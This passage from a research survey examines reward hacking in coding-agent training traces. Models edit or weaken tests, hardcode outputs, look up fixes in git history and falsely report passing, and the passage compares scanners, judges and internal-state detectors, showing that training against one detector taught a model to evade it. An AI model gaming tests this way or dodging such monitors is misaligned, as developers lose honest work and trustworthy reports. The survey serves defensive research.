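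A scanner then parses every shell command and assigns it a risk level. It rejects any trace that uses `git reflog` or `git blame`, whatever the reason, and allows commands such as `git log` and `git diff` only if they pass further checks on how the agent used them. These commands also have ordinary uses, so the scanner must discard some legitimate traces. Its rules cover git, so it would need more rules to catch an agent that downloads the fix with `curl`. No command scanner can catch an agent that writes the fix from memory.

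Most of the remaining traces did not solve their tasks. The paper reports a pass rate of 40.6%, but its counts (65,244 passing traces out of 207,489) work out to 31.4%.

Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026) and Nebius both select traces by test result, and both used the same teacher as Tao and colleagues. Together AI keeps traces whose final patch passes all the tests, and removes tasks that overlap with SWE-bench Verified and repositories without a permissive licence. Nebius removes patches that cannot be applied to the repository, then trains its students only on traces that resolved the issue. Neither describes filtering out hacks or removing later commits.

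| Collection | Teacher | Traces used to train students | Described steps against hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 18,100, of which 14,100 passed | Remove later commits; drop passing traces that modified tests |
| Ahmad and colleagues | MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B | 207,489, of which 65,244 passed | Drop traces that modified tests or used suspicious git commands |
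| Together AI | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 155,144, all of which passed | None |
| Nebius | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 32,161, all of which passed | None |

In its prompt, Together AI tells the teacher not to modify the tests, which may have prevented some tampering, but doesn't warn it against looking up the fix. Since Tao and colleagues caught the same teacher reading later commits, the two collections without a hack filter may well contain traces in which it did this, though someone would have to search them to find out how many.

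### How filtering changes benchmark scores

The usual way to test a filter is to train one student on filtered traces and another on unfiltered traces, then compare their benchmark scores. Even the basic filter, which removes traces that failed their tests, often makes little difference to the scores.

*Terminal-Universe* reports this comparison for Qwen3.5-27B on command-line tasks that involve one codebase and on harder ones that require the agent to read a second codebase and carry something over from it.

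*Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on its own attempts after a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had corrected them step by step. For spreadsheet tasks, the paper compared training on all the traces with training on only the successful ones.

| Filter and benchmark | Traces, before → after filtering | Student's score, before → after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues: drop low-quality passing traces | 14,600 → 14,100 | 40.4% → 41.0% |
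| *Terminal-Universe*: keep passing traces, one codebase | 35,100 → 25,400 | 56.0% → 56.4% |
| *Terminal-Universe*: keep passing traces, two codebases | 7,100 → 3,500 | 53.2% → 55.4% |
| Ye and colleagues: keep successful traces, spreadsheets | 691 → 487 | 43.0% → 44.0% |
| Ahmad and colleagues: keep passing traces, SWE-bench Verified | 207,489 → 65,244 | 58.1% → 55.3% with reasoning; 59.8% → 57.7% without |
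| Ahmad and colleagues: keep passing traces, SWE-bench Multilingual | 207,489 → 65,244 | 47.6% → 40.5% with reasoning; 57.1% → 49.6% without |

The gains are small enough to be due to chance. Tao and colleagues' gain of 0.6 points amounts to three tasks out of 500. In *Terminal-Universe*, repeated runs of the same student varied by 2 to 3 points, as much as the larger of the two gains. Ye and colleagues tested on 100 spreadsheet tasks, so the gain from their filter was one task. When they repeated the filtered training with two other random seeds, the students scored 43.0% and 49.0%.

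Ahmad and colleagues conclude that leaving out unresolved traces is counterproductive, because students benefit from seeing work on real repositories even when the fix fails. But their full set is about three times as large as the set of passing traces. A fairer test would compare students trained on the passing traces with students trained on an equally large random sample of the full set.

How a trace was produced can matter much more than whether it passed. *Terminal-Universe* first trained its student on 35,800 recorded traces from public collections, which lowered the student's average score from 47.0% to 36.7%. It then rebuilt the environments, had Qwen3.7-Max solve the same tasks again, and trained on the new traces instead, without filtering them by test result. This raised the score to 52.1%.

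Ye and colleagues found something similar on chemistry problems about which starting materials produce a given molecule. In one version the reviewing model could see the correct answer, and in another it had only general guidance on how to work, such as listing several candidates and checking each one. The table shows how often the collected attempts succeeded and how well the student did after training on all of them.

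| Reviewer's information | Successful attempts in the training set | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| No review or training | – | 12% |
| Neither guidance nor answer | 44.2% | 11% |
| The correct answer | 98.6% | 15% |
| Guidance on how to work | 59.4% | 30% |

The researchers think a reviewer that has the answer tends to make shortcut corrections that don't carry over to new problems. A teacher that looks up a published fix effectively has the answer too. Its traces pass nearly every check, but a student may learn little from them about solving the task.

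### Why the score can't show inherited hacking

Suppose two student models each attempt 100 tasks. One solves 50 honestly and fails the rest, while the other solves 47 honestly and passes three more by hacking the tests. Both score 50%. If the developers then change the benchmark so that the hacks fail, the second model scores 47% and looks like a slightly weaker honest model.

A filter for hacks may also remove very few traces. Tao and colleagues removed about 3% of theirs, and not all of those were hacks. Removing so few would hardly change how many tasks a student can solve, even if it completely prevented the student from learning to hack tests. Testing the student right after supervised fine-tuning can also miss the hacking entirely, as it would have in Countdown-Code.

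Tao and colleagues give indirect evidence of what their student models learned. They scored the students on two releases of SWE-bench Verified. The repositories in the older release may still contain the commits with the fixes, but those in the newer release don't.

| Student | Older release | Newer release | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 44.4% | 42.2% | 2.2 points (11 tasks) |
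| 32 billion parameters | 57.6% | 52.6% | 5.0 points (25 tasks) |

Both students had trained on traces from cleaned repositories, but they did better when the fix might be in the repository's history. This suggests that they sometimes looked it up. They could have learned to search from traces in which the teacher searched without success, or they could have already done so before training. Tao and colleagues didn't count the students' searches or train a student on uncleaned repositories for comparison. Some of the difference may also be due to chance.

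A direct test would train one student on the original traces and one on the cleaned traces, give both students tasks that can be hacked, and count the hacks. Countdown-Code did this for test tampering in a number puzzle. The comparisons of repository traces above report only task scores.

Ye and colleagues measured a different bad habit in this way, running the same command at least five times in one attempt. A student that imitated GPT-5.6 Sol's traces did this in 13.0% of spreadsheet attempts and 20.8% of attempts at AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated phone and web applications. A student trained on corrected versions of its own attempts did it in 0.0% and 1.2%, respectively. Builders could count test edits and history searches the same way, using the traces that benchmark runs already produce.

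### Comparing files and scanning commands

The simplest way to detect test tampering is to compare the test files before and after the attempt. Finding hardcoded outputs requires searching the solution for values copied from the tests.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, tested these methods at scale, collecting 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming contest problems, with up to three turns each. The model could edit the tests in one version, while in the other the tests were read-only and special-casing was the main way to cheat. They told the model to pass the tests "by any means necessary", and in the read-only version they added that printing the expected outputs would count as success.

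GPT-5.4 judged most of the attempts. The rest had failed the tests and left the test file unchanged, so a simple rule labelled them as honest. About a fifth of all attempts contained a shortcut. In the read-only version, the rate was about 1% without the explicit permission to cheat.

The table gives each detector's AUC, the probability that it scores a shortcut higher than an honest attempt at the same problem. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

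| Detector | Editable tests | Read-only tests | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the final code and tests | 0.988 | 0.500 | 0.816 |
| The same, plus values copied from the visible tests | 0.991 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Qwen3-8B as a judge | 0.672 | 0.995 | 0.785 |
| The model's internal states | 0.981 | 0.997 | 0.987 |
| Internal states and file features combined | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

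When the model could edit the tests, 98.2% of the shortcuts in the evaluation set involved editing them, and a check of the files' structure found nearly all of these shortcuts. The same check was useless when the tests were read-only, but adding a search for copied values solved most of that problem. These checks take about a millisecond on an ordinary processor, so a builder could run them on every trace.

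The results probably overstate how well the file checks work. GPT-5.4 was given a similar comparison of the files when it assigned the labels, so the labels and the detectors relied on some of the same evidence. Contest solutions are also short, whereas repository patches contain many constants that legitimately match values in the tests, so the checks would probably produce more false positives on patches.

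File checks can't find looked-up solutions or false reports of testing, so a builder also has to examine the commands and the closing report.

### Shortcuts that pass hidden tests

Hidden tests work well against special-casing in this dataset. In the read-only version, 16,490 shortcuts passed the visible tests. Of these, 16,340 (about 99%) failed at least one of 12 hidden cases, and the other 150 passed them all. Hidden tests for repository tasks often cover much less, so they would probably reject fewer shortcuts.

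The 150 also show why it matters how a detector's training examples are labeled. Jiang and colleagues trained some detectors on labels that marked every attempted shortcut, and others on labels that marked only successful exploits, which passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. Under the second kind of label, the 150 counted as honest, as did every shortcut that failed the visible tests.

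On problems with editable tests, detectors trained on successful exploits did poorly at finding attempted shortcuts, with AUCs from 0.13 to 0.65. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector usually rated honest attempts as more suspicious than shortcuts. Detectors trained on all attempts reached 0.96 or higher.

Anyone building a trace dataset needs the broader label even after discarding every failing trace, because a trace that ends in a correct patch can still contain tampering.

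### Language models as judges

A language model can read the whole trace, including the reasoning and commands, and does not need a separate rule for each trick. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a benchmark for testing how well models detect hacks this way. Of its 517 traces, 249 are honest and the rest contain hacks from 54 categories. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the traces, and three software engineers reviewed them and rejected about a fifth.

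The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read one trace at a time and 63% when it read traces in groups. The paper describes the second figure as the share of hacks detected, but both are macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for hacks and for honest traces. On a benchmark with this mix, a judge that called every trace honest would score about 33%, and one that guessed at random would score about 50%, which is higher than GPT-5.2's score on single traces.

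Most of the errors were probably missed hacks. Claude Opus 4.5 never raised a false alarm on single traces but found very few hacks, and the three best judges unanimously flagged only 3.5% of honest traces as hacks.

Deshpande and colleagues read 34 traces for each judge to see what had gone wrong. Judges often called a trace honest because the user in it had accepted the work. They also trusted agents that openly described what they were doing, and dismissed some hacks as poor engineering. When they succeeded, they usually quoted the suspicious code, worked out what it would do, and compared it with a legitimate solution.

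When judges recognised that a trace contained a hack, they were fairly good at identifying test tampering, scoring 0.6 to 0.95. They scored only 0 to 0.4 on information leaks and tool misuse, which include some abuses of web search. Judges are therefore weakest on hacks similar to looked-up solutions, which file checks can't find either.

Reading traces in groups helped every judge, probably because honest traces gave them something to compare with. The judges also did better when a larger share of the group was honest. This is good news for builders, since most of their traces should be honest. Builders also usually have several attempts at each task, and comparing those might work even better than comparing unrelated traces, but Deshpande and colleagues did not test that.

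The benchmark may not represent the hacks in real collections. Its examples were meant to be subtle and take careful thought to detect, so hacks in a real collection with many plain `return True` edits could be easier to find. The model also invented the traces, including the tool outputs.

### Reading the model's internal states

While a model writes code, it computes a long list of numbers for each token at each of its layers. These internal states can contain information that the written text doesn't. Jiang and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise shortcuts from them. For token $i$, it computes a score

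$$u_i = w^{\top}\,\mathrm{LN}\big([h_{18}(i);\, h_{24}(i)]\big) + b$$

Here $h_{18}(i)$ and $h_{24}(i)$ are the states at layers 18 and 24, joined into one list, and $\mathrm{LN}$ puts the numbers on a common scale. The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are learned from labelled attempts. An attempt's score is the average of its eight highest token scores, so a short suspicious passage can stand out in a long, mostly ordinary program.

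This classifier alone had an AUC of 0.987, almost the same as the file checks. Combining the file checks with several such classifiers raised the AUC to 0.997. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of honest attempts, the combination caught 99% of the shortcuts.

Missed hacks matter more than false alarms to someone building a trace collection. Suppose a collection has 100,000 traces and 1.2% are hacks. A detector with these error rates would catch 1,188 of the 1,200 hacks and discard 988 honest traces. Nearly half of the discarded traces would be honest, but that is only 1% of the honest data. Hacks would fall to about 0.01% of the remaining traces. A cautious judge that caught half the hacks without any false alarms would leave 600 hacks, or about 0.6% of the remaining traces.

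Developers cannot count on those error rates for real repository traces, because the detector was trained on one small model that had permission to cheat, and the labels describe only the final files. The detector also needs the teacher's internal states, which developers who buy traces from a closed model do not have. Jiang and colleagues also ran the finished files through the model again and read its states then, which worked equally well. Developers could try this by running a closed teacher's traces through an open model, but Jiang and colleagues used the same model that had written the code.

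The detector can also stop hacking during reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the reward

$$R - \lambda\psi$$

where $R$ is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise, $\psi$ is the detector's score between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Without a penalty, 82% to 91% of the passing attempts were hacks. With $\lambda$ at 2 or 10, the share fell to between 1% and 5%, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%. At 0.5, the penalty hardly worked, because even a clearly detected hack still earned more than an honest failure.

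Training against a detector can also teach a model to evade it. When the researchers trained against a detector based on the words in the final files, the model stopped writing the telltale comments but kept cheating. By step 240, the detector missed 339 of 344 shortcuts, and hacks made up 46% of passing attempts. The detector based on internal states still flagged 96% of them.

A builder who filters a teacher's traces should therefore not rely on the detector that developers used to train the teacher. Most hacks that remain after that training are ones the detector misses, so running it again would remove few of them. The same applies to the Qwen Team's monitor, which checks for known ways to look up a fix.

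### Masking the bad steps

Discarding a trace also discards its useful steps. Builders can instead keep the trace and mask its bad steps in the SFT loss, as they already mask tool outputs.

Tao and colleagues use masking for ordinary errors. They search the terminal output for error messages and mask the teacher's step that caused each one, unless the error came from running tests or reproducing a bug, since those steps are part of normal debugging. With the rest of the training unchanged, masking raised the 8-billion-parameter student's score from 40.2% to 42.2% and the 32-billion-parameter student's from 50.4% to 52.6%.

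This method wouldn't catch most hacks, because they don't cause errors. An edit that weakens an assertion, for example, still runs. Slinko and colleagues' Step Rejection Fine-Tuning also keeps flawed traces and masks their bad steps, but builders could use it against hacks only if they could tell which steps were hacks, and a detector that gives one score for the whole trace can't identify them.

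The `median` example shows which steps a builder would have to mask:

```
1  edit stats.py         take the middle element
2  run pytest            1 failed, 1 passed
3  edit test_stats.py    weaken the assertion        mask
4  run pytest            2 passed
5  edit test_stats.py    restore the assertion
6  edit stats.py         average the two middle elements
7  run pytest            2 passed
8  closing report        "Both tests pass."
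```

With step 3 masked, the student learns to undo a weakened test and repair the function. If the trace had instead ended after step 4 with the same closing report, masking only the edit would teach the student to report success based on a test that the teacher had weakened. The builder would have to mask the report as well, which would leave little of value beyond the first attempt.

Masking can also apply to part of a step. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the student's work, and its reasoning sometimes discussed the student's proposal as a reviewer would. The researchers searched for such language and masked the reasoning in 8.2% of the 4,082 corrected steps, but the student still trained on the commands in those steps. A builder could also mask reasoning about how to satisfy the tests. Azarbal and colleagues suspect that such reasoning spreads hacking even when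 the solutions are honest. Neither Tao and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues tested whether their masks reduce hacking.

### Correcting steps before they enter the trace

Ye and colleagues' main method goes further than masking. The student proposes each step, and the reviewing model accepts or replaces it before it runs. For example, if the student proposes a closing report without having checked its work, the reviewer can replace the report with a command that performs the check, so that the trace contains a real check and its result.

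Students learned some of these checks. In 17 spreadsheet tasks, the original model had reopened and checked the saved file only when extra software made it do so. After training, it did this in all 17 without the software. In AppWorld, it confirmed changes in only 6 of 12 comparable tasks.

This could reduce unsupported claims of verification, because the student would practise running the check as well as reporting it. Ye and colleagues measured the checks but not the honesty of the closing reports, and their tasks didn't involve software tests that an agent could edit.

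The method requires much more computation because a second model has to read every step. On the chemistry problems, an attempt with review took about 2.4 times as long as one without. The method also needs a capable reviewer. When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reviewed its own work on these problems without special guidance, its success rate fell from 16% to 12%.

### Asking for the hack during training

In inoculation prompting, the builder leaves the hack in the trace but edits the prompt before training to request it, for example by asking for code that only has to work on the visible tests. This instruction is absent when people use the student.

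Ordinary training on a hack $y$ for task $x$ raises $p(y \mid x)$, while training with an added instruction $s$ that asks for the hack raises $p(y \mid x, s)$. The student can then learn to hack as a way of following an unusual instruction, so training changes its normal behavior less. Some hacking may still spread to prompts without the instruction.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on special-cased solutions, with prompts that asked for code that works on the provided test cases and fails on other inputs. These models learned less of the hacking than models trained with ordinary prompts, and kept most of what they had learned about programming. Instructions that made a model hack more before training tended to protect it better from learning to hack during training.

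The experiment by Azarbal and colleagues points the same way, since GPT-4o-mini hacked less when the instruction to hack stayed in its training prompts.

The student still learns how to hack, and may do so whenever a user's request resembles the training instruction, so the wording of that instruction matters. In its prompt, Together AI tells the agent to "revise your implementation until all tests pass", an ordinary request from a programmer. If that sentence were used as the inoculation, a student could learn to hack in response to normal requests. Users are much less likely to accidentally give a more explicit instruction, such as a request to hardcode the test outputs.

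Inoculation is also harder when hacks are rare. If builders add the instruction to every trace in a collection where 1.2% contain hacks, almost 99% of the traces will show the teacher ignoring it. The student may learn that the instruction means little, which would weaken the protection. Builders can avoid this by adding the instruction only to traces with hacks, but they then have to find those traces, and could remove them instead. Inoculation is therefore most useful when hacks are common or when the traces that contain them are too valuable to lose.
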